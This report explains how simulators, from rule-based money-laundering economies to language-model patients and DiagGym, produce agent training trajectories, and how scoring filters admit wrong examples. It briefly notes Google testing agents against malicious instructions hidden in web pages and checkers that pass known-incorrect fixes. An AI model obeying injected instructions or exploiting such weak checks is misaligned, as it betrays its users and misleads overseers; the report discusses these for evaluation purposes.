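# Synthetic Training Trajectories from Simulators as a Substitute for Restricted Real-World Records

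## What would simulated trajectories replace?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. For example, an agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, check the refund rules, issue the refund and write back to the customer. A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, showing what the agent saw, what it did and what came back at each step. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), an Amazon paper on repairing faulty agents, lists what a trajectory holds besides the conversation: the agent's written reasoning, its calls to software tools, the documents it retrieved and the user's reactions.

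Developers train agents on trajectories, and real work is the obvious source of good examples. Hospitals, banks and companies have decades of records of people doing the tasks that agents are now meant to do, but they mostly can't share them. Developers can instead use a simulator, a program that responds to the agent's actions in place of the real world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves, including the role of chance, and then runs that behaviour. The output of the run is the training data. If an agent acts inside the simulator, the output is a trajectory that involves no real patient or customer. The rest of this report examines how far such trajectories can replace real records.

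### The records, and why their owners keep them back

"Restricted records" here means records of real events that their owners cannot share for training because of law, contract, confidentiality or security. The reasons vary by type of record.

Patient records fall under medical confidentiality and health-privacy law, and they are hard to anonymize because a rare diagnosis together with a date and a district may fit only one person. Bank transactions show where someone lives, shops and worships and whom they pay. Banks also guard their fraud cases because these would show a fraudster what the bank's checks catch and miss. Security logs pose a similar but more serious risk, since they contain the names of machines and accounts and show which intrusions worked, all of which could help the next intruder. Customers give their addresses and card numbers, and sometimes describe a divorce or a debt,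 to get a problem solved, without expecting their conversations to train a model. Internal company files mix trade secrets with other firms' confidential terms and whatever the staff wrote about each other. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the sale of old workplace chats for the last of these reasons. "It's identifiable people," he told Forbes, as Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*.

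### A clinic with 50,000 telephone calls

The calculations throughout use an invented example. A clinic holds confidential records of 50,000 telephone calls in which nurses questioned callers and classified each case as emergency, same-day appointment or routine. Of these calls, 500 (1%) were true emergencies. The clinic wants an agent that can do the nurses' job, but the developer building it is not allowed to have the records.

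So the developer builds simulated callers. Each is a user simulator (a simulator that plays a person), in this case a language model with a case card that the agent never sees. The card lists the caller's age and complaint, the facts he will mention only if asked, and the correct level of urgency.

One card describes a 58-year-old man who is having a heart attack but believes it is indigestion. He says his stomach has been bad since breakfast and asks what he can take for it. The agent asks when the pain began, and he says about seven. It asks whether the pain goes anywhere else, and he mentions that his left arm aches, which he puts down to gardening. The agent then checks his file at the clinic, which is also simulated, and finds a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. It classes the call as an emergency and tells him to ring for an ambulance at once. The trajectory is the full sequence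 of these steps, including any reasoning the agent wrote down between them.

The reward function is the rule that turns a trajectory into a score. The clinic's rule gives 6 points for the correct level of urgency and 1 point for each of four things the agent should establish: when the symptoms began, whether the pain spreads, whether the caller is short of breath, and what medicines he takes. Ordinary code can check the urgency against the card. Checking the other four requires reading the transcript, so the developer uses an automated judge, a language model that scores trajectories against written criteria. The indigestion call gets 9 out of 10 because the agent never asked about breathing.

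A filter then builds the training set by keeping every trajectory τ whose score R(τ) is at least some threshold, here 8. A call with the wrong urgency can score at most 4, so it is always excluded, provided the card is right. A call with the correct urgency is included even if it has only two of the four questions. The heart attack call enters the training set even though it is missing a question.

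Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen trajectories by adjusting its internal numbers so that, given a call up to a certain point, the agent's next action in the kept transcript becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the developer adjusts it towards those that score higher. A speaker from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for such training, said in a talk on the site AI Engineer that this adjustment "nudges the model towards getting higher reward".

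Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning treat failed attempts differently. Say the agent takes the indigestion call four times and scores 9, 7, 3 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning with a cutoff score of 8 trains on the first attempt and discards the other three. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each score with the group average, here 5, and makes the attempts that scored 9 and 7 more likely and those that scored 3 and 1 less likely. Reinforcement learning also needs the simulator to run during training, while supervised fine-tuning needs only a file of the filtered calls. The clinic could share that file with an outside developer much as it might have shared the recordings, which makes the file look like a substitute for them.

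### What the real calls are good for

Real records have three uses in building an agent. They show how skilled people act and how the world responds, and they provide a test of whether the finished agent works. A simulator can replace real records for one of these uses but not the others, so this section considers each use separately, with the clinic's calls as the example.

When a caller reports indigestion, an experienced nurse asks about arm pain. A model that imitates thousands of her calls can pick up this habit without anyone stating it as a rule. Demand for such demonstrations is strong enough that Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Meta explained that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (The Verge, quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*, 2026). *Meta's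 Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the programme had caused a leak inside the company by June.

No nurse takes part in the simulated calls. The agent generates the questions itself, starting from what its language model learned from public text, and the score identifies the better attempts. The nurse's skill therefore enters mainly through the reward function, since someone had to choose those four questions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, describes the same arrangement for slide decks, in which a vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint for the model to practise in and hires consultants and designers to write the grading criteria. But experts can only write down what they think of, and much of the appeal of imitation was that it also captured what they would leave out. The recordings also include tired nurses and bad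 habits, though, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that only imitates them to outperform the nurses, whereas training on scores at least makes that possible.

A simulator most directly replaces records as a source of evidence about how the world responds. The clinic's recordings show that people with heart attacks say "indigestion", that they ramble, and that some hang up halfway. Logs of agents at work contain the same sort of evidence, and Zhao and colleagues built their system to search past trajectories for users who correct the agent, rephrase their request or give up. For training an agent, however, recordings are limited because they show only what followed the question the nurse asked. If the agent asks something else in its second turn, the rest of the recording is of little use, because nobody knows what the caller would have said. A simulated caller will answer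 any question, but how closely its answers match a real caller's depends on what its builders knew about callers.

Then there is the test. Before the agent picks up a real telephone, the clinic wants to know how many heart attacks it will miss. The 50,000 calls can help here if the clinic knows what became of the callers. An agent that missed one emergency in twenty would miss about 25 of the 500, and somebody could go through those 25 and see why. (Even so, a recording tests the agent's judgment better than its questioning, for the reason just given.)

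One advantage of simulated tests is that their makers know the right answers. Zhao and colleagues developed their system on a confidential Amazon product and could not release the data. For their published evaluation they wrote 75 synthetic traces, 60 with a dissatisfied user and a planted fault and 15 without. Because they had planted the faults themselves, they could check every diagnosis, which real logs rarely allow. But a simulated test can't expose an error that it shares with the training. If every simulated heart attack patient mentions his arm when the agent asks, the agent will do well in both training and testing, but the clinic won't know how it handles a woman having a heart attack whose main complaint is exhaustion.

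Actual projects divide the jobs differently. For programming, according to ChinaTalk, vendors buy companies' code archives, including bugs and the engineers' fixes. The developer gives the model the code from before a fix and checks whether it finds the bug. Here real records provide both the world and the test, and the model need not imitate the engineer. Google instead uses a closed imitation of the internet, which it calls its Mirror Dimension, where browsing agents fill in forms and make pretend purchases on invented shops and social networks. According to El Español's *La IA a través del espejo* (2026), the main purpose is to check whether Google's safeguards stop an agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Here the simulation provides both the world and the test, and there seems to be little reason to run the test on real shops.

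### Replacing the records or adding to them

Liu and David note that synthetic data can enrich real data or replace it completely. These are very different claims. For the clinic, complete replacement would mean using no recorded calls in any part of the training. Supplementing would mean, for example, that 500 callers consent and the developer trains on their calls and 20,000 simulated ones. If the resulting agent beats one trained on the 500 calls alone, then the simulated calls added something. This would not show that the 500 real calls were dispensable, since they may have offset errors in the simulated ones.

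In an intermediate case, the clinic's own staff could read the 50,000 calls and write the case cards from them. This is easy to mistake for complete replacement because the training set would contain no real calls, but the project would still depend on the records throughout. The arrangement may suit the clinic well, but it doesn't help a developer whose clinic won't let anyone read the calls for this purpose, or who has no clinic.

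### A market in invented firms and dead ones

Companies are spending money on both simulated workplaces and real files. The broadcaster WOWO, relaying a report in *The Atlantic*, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that the technology company Turing invented so that agents could practise office work. Turing gave it accounts, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Another simulation in the same report is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living home, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate, of a kind that a real law firm could never hand over. However, these simulations also reflect their inventors' assumptions. The staff of Cirrus Sleep burn out regularly and rarely take time off, so an agent that trains there is training in somebody's idea of a normal office. Investors evidently expect simulated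 workplaces to be profitable. Plato, a San Francisco startup that builds simulated jobs for agents, raised $16 million in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

Other buyers want real records. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up failed startups, has arranged nearly 100 sales of their emails, chats and code over about a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Jacobs. The largest deal involves Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google won the auction for its internal files in August with a bid of $10 million, and micro1, which supplies AI training data, then tried to top it with $12.5 million (Shao, 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*). The archive includes 100 million emails and 500 million Teams chats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million*.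 Google's bid comes to less than two cents a message, even if the whole amount is assigned to the messages.

The terms of Spirit Airlines' data sale to Google suggest what buyers value and what they can't get. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* reports that a third party must remove personal details but preserve the links between particular emails, IT tickets and code revisions. Those links make the messages something like a trajectory, with a problem, the steps people took and the result. A judge approved the sale in November only after Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents, according to Smalley (2026), *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Passenger profiles were never on offer. A buyer with $10 million can therefore get a bankrupt airline's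 office correspondence, but not the part of the archive that most resembles a clinic's calls. Experts who spoke to Law360 doubted that even the rest would be of much use if too much detail was removed, according to *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*.

These purchases show that the buyers think real files contain something extra, but they don't prove that invented offices aren't good enough. In at least one case, the files are themselves raw material for simulators. In October micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over twelve months on company data, with payments of more than $1 million for the most unusual collections. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that the company removes personal information "when relevant", may rewrite some of the data synthetically, and builds simulated workplaces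 in which agents practise. micro1 says it uses real data because real business involves incomplete information and "exceptions that require judgment". This is a sales pitch, but it also implies that simulators have to be based on real records to include those features.

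## Where does a simulator get its knowledge of the real world?

The clinic's simulated caller mentions his aching arm only because a person or a model supplied the fact that heart attacks can cause arm pain. Simulators get such facts from four main sources. Experts can write down rules and equations. Developers can run working software and fill it with invented data. They can prompt a language model to play a person or a tool, relying on what it learned from public text. They can also train a model on the restricted records themselves. This produces a world model, a simulator that has learned from data to predict what follows from an action. Projects often mix these sources, so asking where each fact in a simulator came from is more useful than asking what type of simulator it is.

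### Rules written by experts

Rule-based simulators are much older than language models. In the simplest case an equation does all the work, but Liu and David point out that an equation of motion gives the same answer every time, while training needs variety. Simulators therefore add chance. A discrete-event simulation of the clinic's telephone line would be a series of random events that each change the situation: a call comes in, a nurse picks up, a caller gives up waiting. An agent-based simulation gives many individuals their own rules and runs them together. ("Agent" has an older meaning here and covers any simulated individual, with or without AI.)

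AMLworld is a well-documented example from banking. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues built it at IBM to help researchers detect money laundering, the practice of moving criminal income around to hide its source, and describe it in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023). It simulates an economy of people, companies and banks. People earn salaries, draw pensions and shop, and companies pay staff and suppliers. A few inhabitants make money from one of nine crimes, such as smuggling or extortion, and have to launder it.

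AMLworld produces a table of payments, each labelled as laundering or not. It can label every payment because it tracks criminal money from one account to the next. If A pays B $100 of criminal income, B passes $50 to C and C passes $25 to D, all three payments are labelled as laundering. Real banks can't produce such labels, since they miss most laundering and each bank sees only its own customers' payments. AMLworld doesn't respond to an AI agent's actions, so it supplies case files for an agent to investigate rather than an environment to practise in, but its builders also had to find facts about the real world to base it on.

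Altman and colleagues used no real transactions to build AMLworld. Its salaries and pensions follow 2018 figures from the US tax authority, and 62.5% of its simulated people have a salary, in line with the Department of Labor's workforce participation figure. Altman and colleagues then compared the output with Federal Reserve data on how many payments people make and whether they pay by cheque, card or transfer, and found rough agreement.

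The laundering itself was harder to calibrate because nobody has a complete count of it. Altman and colleagues used a study of real data from a major Italian bank. Its researchers had searched for cases where money from several accounts gathers in one and then scatters again, or where money from one account scatters across several and then gathers in another. They found 855 instances among 180 million transactions. Altman and colleagues convert this to about one laundering transaction in 21,000, and report that the same two patterns make up one transaction in 21,440 in their largest low-crime dataset.

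This match is weaker than it looks. The Italian bank had one pattern for every 210,000 transactions, so the figure of 21,000 implies about ten transactions per pattern, but Altman and colleagues report only that each pattern had fewer than 20 accounts. The two patterns also account for only 8,212 of the 100,604 laundering transactions in the simulated dataset, or about 8%, and the Italian study can't be used to check the rest. The study's researchers could also count only the laundering they found.

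Altman and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to AMLworld's settings can shift the overall laundering rate considerably. In the versions they published, the rate ranges from one transaction in 807 to one in 1,948. On the smallest datasets, detectors trained on the higher-rate version and tested on the lower-rate version scored at or near 0 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed laundering and false alarms.

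A simulator of this kind contains only what its builders thought of or looked up. AMLworld's criminals launder money through eight standard patterns and some ordinary business, such as paying employees. The simulator leaves out any trick that real launderers use but no investigator has described. Real records still contributed indirectly, since tax statistics come from people's tax returns and the Italian count came from confidential bank data. AMLworld could be built without real transactions because other people had already counted them and published the totals.

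Sometimes the owner of the records supplies the totals directly. BankSim, which *Follow the Trail* describes in a review of fraud detection, simulates card payments using aggregated data from a bank in Spain. It produced 594,643 payments, of which 7,200 were fraudulent. The bank's data shaped the ordinary shopping, but the fraud follows known signatures and the designers' own settings, under which thieves steal three cards on average and make about two fraudulent payments a day. The bank's totals were therefore least useful for simulating fraud, the part a fraud detector most needs to learn from.

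One big advantage of rules is that researchers can change them, whereas they can't rerun a real bank's year with one crime removed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses AMLSim, an earlier laundering simulator, for stress tests that remove a laundering pattern or weaken a warning sign and check whether the system's verdict changes as it should.

### Working software with invented contents

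Much of what an agent needs to know for office work and customer service is how software behaves, and developers can get this from the software itself, as with the PowerPoint clone in the previous section. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used test suites that work in a similar way. TAU-2 has roughly 300 tasks at an airline, a retailer and a telecommunications company. Its simulated customers can also use tools and change things, so the agent sometimes has to guide a customer through a step instead of doing it. BFCL includes about 800 multi-turn tasks in areas such as share trading, vehicle control and social media, and a typical task takes 5 to 20 rounds of tool use.

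In an environment of this kind, nobody has to guess how the system would respond. If the agent cancels a booking, the booking is gone when the agent next looks. The clinic could install a second copy of its own appointment system and fill it with fictitious patients. An agent that tried to book two people into one slot would then get the same error message that a nurse gets.

The software can't show what a real database contains. After ten years of use, the clinic's real system might list one woman twice, under her maiden and married names. It might have an allergy typed into an address field, and free slots, which every nurse knows to ignore, for a doctor who retired in the spring. An invented database contains such errors only if its author thinks to add them. The software also can't show which requests come up most often, or what patients say when they make them.

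Another limit is that someone has to build or copy every tool. Lyu and colleagues argue that existing environments cover too few kinds of task, and that live online services are too expensive and unreliable for reinforcement learning, which requires huge numbers of calls to them. They replaced the software with a language model that simulates it.

### A language model that plays the tools

Lyu and colleagues start from short character descriptions drawn from the web, such as a senior engineer who has to repair a database. A large language model works out how such a person would do the job, then invents tools for it, about four per task on average, along with forbidden actions such as restarting the system. The tools don't exist, so when the agent calls one, a second, smaller language model writes a plausible reply.

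The large model also rewrites each task to leave out most of the useful details. For example, the agent might learn only that a shop's checkout page is showing errors again, while the simulated user has a private note that someone has just installed version 2.1 and that the server ran out of memory. The user shares these facts only when the agent asks, so the agent has to ask questions before it acts. The process produced 15,096 tasks in all.

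An invented tool can easily give inconsistent replies, and the agent attempts each task many times during training. If the same request returned a healthy server on one attempt and a dead one on the next, the scores would partly reflect luck. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep a record of every call and reply for each task. The model checks this record first and reuses an earlier reply if the new call means the same thing. After training, the records average about 30 entries, so a whole record fits in the model's instructions.

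This keeps the replies consistent, but it doesn't make them correct. A real database computes its answer from the data it holds, while the language model writes what such an answer usually looks like. If a reply is unrealistic, the record preserves it anyway. The tasks also depend on what the large model can do. Lyu and colleagues have strong models attempt each task and drop it if the attempts leave too many steps undone. This removes badly designed tasks, but presumably some difficult ones too.

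A simulator built on language models gets its knowledge of the real world from the public text those models were trained on. That text includes a great deal about database failures, but it can't include what a company never published, such as a workaround its engineers use every Monday.

### ResidencyRL's 57,000 patients

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to train a medical agent at Google. The agent questions a simulated patient by text message and then submits a diagnosis, a level of urgency and a treatment plan, which a language model grades. The training cases consist of 49,870 ordinary consultations, 5,000 in which the patient holds back a crucial fact, and 2,583 in which the patient's behaviour makes a dangerous mistake likely. Each case goes through four steps.

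First, a program draws the patient's characteristics at random from published statistics. Age follows a government health survey of who used remote consultations in 2021, ethnic group and first name follow census data, and more patients come from bigger cities. The program also draws personality scores from distributions in psychological research, which affect the patient's behavior. For example, an anxious patient exaggerates symptoms and a disagreeable one challenges the doctor.

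The program chooses the medical complaint evenly from 81 conditions, so each condition gets about 600 ordinary cases, however rare it is in reality. Liévin and colleagues did this on purpose so that the agent would see uncommon but dangerous conditions often enough to learn from them. But the agent can't learn from these cases how common each condition is. At the clinic, where only 1% of calls are emergencies, an agent has to know that most apparent indigestion is just indigestion, and it would have to learn that from another source.

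In the second step, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the case: the patient's history, medicines, symptoms, correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. To keep the model from inventing medical facts, Liévin and colleagues take the symptoms from DDXPlus, a public dataset that links diseases to their signs. But DDXPlus is itself synthetic, according to Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who describe its cases in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* as synthesized from prior statistics. Any error in that dataset can therefore carry over into a ResidencyRL case.

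A separate model call then checks the case for contradictions, realism and completeness, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. This can catch a disease that is impossible at the patient's age, or a drug the patient shouldn't be taking. The checker is also Gemini 3.1 Pro. It should find many slips, but if the model is wrong about how a disease presents, it is likely to write the mistake and then approve it.

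The last step removes duplicates. A program breaks each patient summary into overlapping three-character sequences, gives more weight to the rarer ones and compares the summaries. If two summaries have a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program removes one. Because it compares spelling, it removes near-copies but keeps summaries that tell the same story in different words.

### How the simulated patient holds back facts

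Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, plays the patient. On each turn it receives the full case, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. Under its instructions, the patient volunteers mainly the complaint and any worries, and reveals the rest only in answer to a direct question. Replies should stay under about 50 words and answer only the first question if the agent asks several at once. A patient who knows little about medicine might mention "the little white heart pill" without knowing its name.

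The rules are stricter in the 5,000 cases built around a hidden fact. One patient is Wendi, a polite and quiet 33-year-old whose lips have been swelling since last night. The cause is lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug she started taking two weeks ago. The model playing her must not mention lisinopril unless the doctor asks for the name or class of her blood-pressure medicine, so a general question like "Anything else I should know?" isn't enough. In the published example, the agent asks whether she takes blood-pressure medicine, learns that she takes a pill, and asks for its exact name. It then makes the right diagnosis and sends her to emergency care.

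In the cases designed to provoke dangerous mistakes, the model gets extra instructions to mislead. A patient with a disguised emergency plays down the symptoms, blames something harmless and resists going to hospital. The patient gives in after one direct question at the easiest of three levels, but deflects direct questions over several turns at the hardest.

The model also drafts each reply and checks it for eleven kinds of error, including being too cooperative and including information a patient wouldn't know. It still breaks its rules sometimes. For example, when Wendi's doctor asks for the name of the drug and how long she has taken it, she answers both questions when she should have answered only the first.

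The larger uncertainty is whether real patients withhold information in this way. Liévin and colleagues cite research showing that patients hide information from doctors. But a real Wendi might read out the label without being asked, insist that the pill has nothing to do with it, or have forgotten that she takes it. The simulated Wendi reliably reveals the fact when asked one specific question, because the case is written that way. The agent also started out as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same model that plays the patient, so the simulated patient may understand its questions more readily than a stranger would.

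The simulation omits some things altogether. The agent can recommend a blood test, but no result comes back, and it can prescribe a drug, but the patient never gets better or worse.

### A simulator trained on hospital records

Qiu and colleagues built a simulator, DiagGym, to produce test results. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records. They wanted a simulator because the records have the same gap as the clinic's recordings. If an agent orders a scan that the real doctors never ordered, the record contains no result for it.

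To build it, they first extracted a background for each patient from the hospital's discharge notes, including the complaint, the medical history and the final diagnosis. They excluded patients who had no recorded physical examination, and used a language model to remove those whose diagnosis was already known on arrival. They then ordered each patient's tests by time, starting with the physical examination and adding laboratory, microbiology and imaging results from the day before admission. This left 118,478 patients, of whom 114,239 went into training. The training patients had 4,897 different diseases among them and an average of 29 examinations each.

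DiagGym predicts one result at a time:

eₜ₊₁ = Φ(aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, B)

Here aₜ₊₁ is the test the agent orders next, Eₜ is the list of earlier tests with their results, and B is the patient's background. Φ is a small language model that writes the new result eₜ₊₁ as text, even when the result is a number. Qiu and colleagues trained it by giving it the background and earlier results of real patients and adjusting it to make the results the hospital had recorded more probable.

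The background B includes the final diagnosis, which DiagGym needs to keep test results consistent with the disease. The agent doesn't see the diagnosis and has to work it out. In one example, DiagGym has "appendicitis" as an input, and the patient has abdominal pain that has moved to the lower right. The agent orders a blood count, and DiagGym returns a high count of white blood cells, which fight infection. The agent also orders a scan, which shows a swollen appendix.

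### How well does DiagGym imitate the hospital?

Qiu and colleagues tested DiagGym on 863 patients kept out of training, each with a different disease. For one measure, DiagGym predicted each result from the patient's real earlier results, and a judge rated the prediction against the real result on a scale from 0 to 5. For another, DiagGym built on its own earlier predictions, as it does when an agent is training, and the judge decided whether the whole series made medical sense without contradictions.

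The automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 96.90% of DiagGym's series consistent. Three physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated a random sample of 100 cases. Individually they judged 96%, 94% and 92% of the series coherent, and at least two of the three approved 95%. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues prompted general language models to do the same job without training them on the records:

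| Simulator | Consistent, automated judge | Coherent, majority of physicians | Similarity to real results, physicians (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 96.90% | 95% | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 88.81% | 54% | 4.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.40% | 44% | 3.97 |
| MedGemma-27B | 89.87% | 74% | 3.89 |

The automated judge scored the prompted models far too high, ranking Qwen2.5-72B second when the physicians ranked it last. DiagGym's 96.90% would be hard to trust on the judge's score alone, since the same judge gave 92.40% to a simulator that physicians found incoherent more than half the time. The physicians confirmed DiagGym's high score, but they reviewed only 100 cases, so a result of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

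In the table, the prompted models came close to DiagGym when they had real earlier results to work from, but when they had to build on their own predictions, their results were often inconsistent with one another. DeepSeek-v3 is almost a hundred times larger than DiagGym, so general knowledge of medicine doesn't seem to be enough without the records. This is one comparison by DiagGym's makers, and better prompts or newer models might narrow the gap. It is still a reason to be careful with simulators that rely on prompting alone.

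Qiu and colleagues also compared how much results varied across patients, because a simulator could score well by always returning a typical value. DiagGym's numerical results were much closer to the real distribution than those of the prompted models. Their variance was 4.65, compared with 5.31 in the hospital's data, although the uncertainty around DiagGym's figure is wide.

Qiu and colleagues could check DiagGym only on tests that the hospital's doctors had ordered, because no other real results exist. But they built DiagGym to supply results for tests the doctors hadn't ordered. Doctors order an abdominal scan when they suspect something in the abdomen, so DiagGym learned about these scans from patients with a suspected abdominal problem. If an agent orders one for a patient with a sore throat, DiagGym will produce a report, but there is no way to tell how good the report is.

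DiagGym also reflects where its records came from, and Qiu and colleagues warn of a bias towards emergency and intensive care. They describe DiagGym as a probabilistic model of text, not a verified simulator of how diseases work. Its formula doesn't include treatment or the passing of time, so the patient with appendicitis gets no worse while the agent orders tests.

### Who needed the records?

In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) fitted a statistical model to 20,000 money laundering alerts at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and to the transactions behind them. They then sampled from the model to create SynthAML, a public dataset with the same number of alerts and more than 16 million artificial transactions.

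Fitting a model to records doesn't preserve everything in them. Real customers tend to withdraw round sums, such as 200 or 500 kroner, which produce sharp spikes in the real data. These spikes largely disappeared in SynthAML because the software described each type of amount with a standard smooth curve, and Jensen and colleagues then added random noise to protect confidentiality. A simulation can lose an ordinary habit in this way without anyone deciding to leave it out. Models trained on SynthAML generally did worse on the bank's real alerts than models trained on real data. The best of them scored 64 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, against 76 for the best model trained on real alerts. It is unclear whether the lost spikes contributed to this gap.

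DiagGym lets developers train an agent without showing it any patient records, and Qiu and colleagues used it to train DiagAgent. But they needed 114,239 records to build DiagGym. These were available because a Boston hospital had already released MIMIC-IV, with names and other identifying details removed, to researchers who agree to its conditions. Spar Nord's records were never available this way. The bank generally refuses requests for them, and Jensen and colleagues had access because some of them worked there.

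Training a simulator on records still requires access to them, but the person who needs it is the builder of the simulator, who may be the owner of the records, rather than the developer of the agent. The clinic could train a caller model on its 50,000 recordings and give the developer only the model, if it can legally use the calls for this purpose and the model doesn't repeat what callers said. The developer would have to rely on what the clinic said about how realistic the model was, because checking it requires the recordings. If the clinic declined, the developer would have only published statistics, software and a general language model, and couldn't find out how the clinic's callers differ from what these suggest.

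## How are trajectories scored and filtered, and what slips through?

A simulator can produce as many attempts as the developer can pay for, but most of an untrained agent's attempts may be poor. The developer has to pick out the good ones without reading them all.

The usual procedure is a loop. At the clinic, the developer has a language model write 1,250 case cards. The agent takes a simulated call for each card eight times, with some randomness in its replies so that the attempts differ. This gives 10,000 calls. The reward function scores every call, and the filter keeps those that reach the threshold. A program then removes near-copies, since the agent may handle an easy card in almost the same words all eight times. The developer fine-tunes the agent on the remaining calls, and the new version takes the next 10,000 simulated calls.

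The repeated attempts matter most for difficult cards. If the agent handles a card well in only one of eight attempts, the developer wants it to imitate that attempt, but the scoring has to pick it out.

### Three ways to check a run

An exact check compares the agent's answer with a stored one, as the clinic's code does with the level of urgency. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it typically errs by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of scoring errors and their effect on training. In one of these studies, four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. The clinic can mostly avoid this by making the agent choose from three fixed labels. But an agent that picks at random will then be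 right a third of the time, and an exact check accepts lucky guesses as well as good decisions.

Another option is to check the final state of a database. If an agent says it has refunded a customer, a program can look up whether the refund exists and is for the right amount, so the agent can't pass merely by announcing a refund. It can still pass if it issues the refund and also cancels somebody else's order, unless the test also checks other orders. Software tests can also miss errors they don't check for. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

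Developers use automated judges to assess whatever shows up only in the transcript, and these judges tend to accept too much. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes, and in one study nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

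*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring agents' partial progress on simulated website tasks. One score used the database, one came from a judge, and one rewarded visible activity such as clicking and typing. The database score predicted success best and the activity score worst. The judge overrated attempts in which the page looked right but the database behind it was wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the database score, because the study also used the database to decide which attempts had succeeded. Database tests also can't check whether the agent in the clinic asked about breathing, because no field records it.

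### How many of the kept calls are right?

A call is right if an experienced nurse who listened to it would find nothing wrong. Suppose the agent gets 20% of its 10,000 calls right, and the filter passes 90% of right calls and 10% of wrong ones. These rates are plausible for a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that, measured against a panel of stronger models, wrongly rejected 6.8% and wrongly accepted 10.3% on medical criteria.

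The filter then keeps 1,800 of the 2,000 right calls and 800 of the 8,000 wrong ones. This raises the share of right calls from 20% to 69%, but almost a third of the calls that the model will imitate are still wrong. With a weaker agent that gets only 5% of calls right, the same filter keeps 450 right calls and 950 wrong ones, so just 32% of the kept calls are right.

In general, let p be the share of right calls before filtering, t the share of right calls that pass and f the share of wrong calls that pass. The share of right calls among those kept is

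p′ = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Filtering improves the set if p′ is larger than p. This requires t > tp + f(1 − p), which simplifies to t(1 − p) > f(1 − p), and so to t > f. Right calls only have to pass more often than wrong ones. The size of the improvement is easier to see in odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

The clinic's filter multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 9 to 4 (about 69%), and odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 9 to 19 (about 32%). The judge from the mathematics study would multiply the odds by only about 2.5, which would raise 20% to 38%.

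Since the improvement depends on the ratio of t to f, a developer with plenty of simulated calls can use a strict filter. A filter that passed only 30% of right calls and 1% of wrong ones would keep 600 right calls and 80 wrong ones, so 88% of the calls it kept would be right. The resulting set would be much smaller, though, and would probably contain too many easy calls.

Averages also don't show which cards the wrong calls come from. Suppose the agent never handles a certain card correctly. If it makes eight attempts and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the filter, the chance that at least one bad call gets through is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Every training example from that card is then wrong, and the agent most needs good examples for difficult cards like this one.

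### Tasks that nobody can complete

An agent can also fail because the task is broken. Zhang and colleagues had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, and tasks to perform on them. They then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6%.

One broken task, which looked fine at a glance, was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was $24.99 in the shop's product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and there was no button to place an order.

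Zhang and colleagues used ordinary code and language models to find and repair such faults, which raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%. Because the repair process used the same kind of search, they also replayed a sample of 240 tasks themselves and found that 91.7% could be completed.

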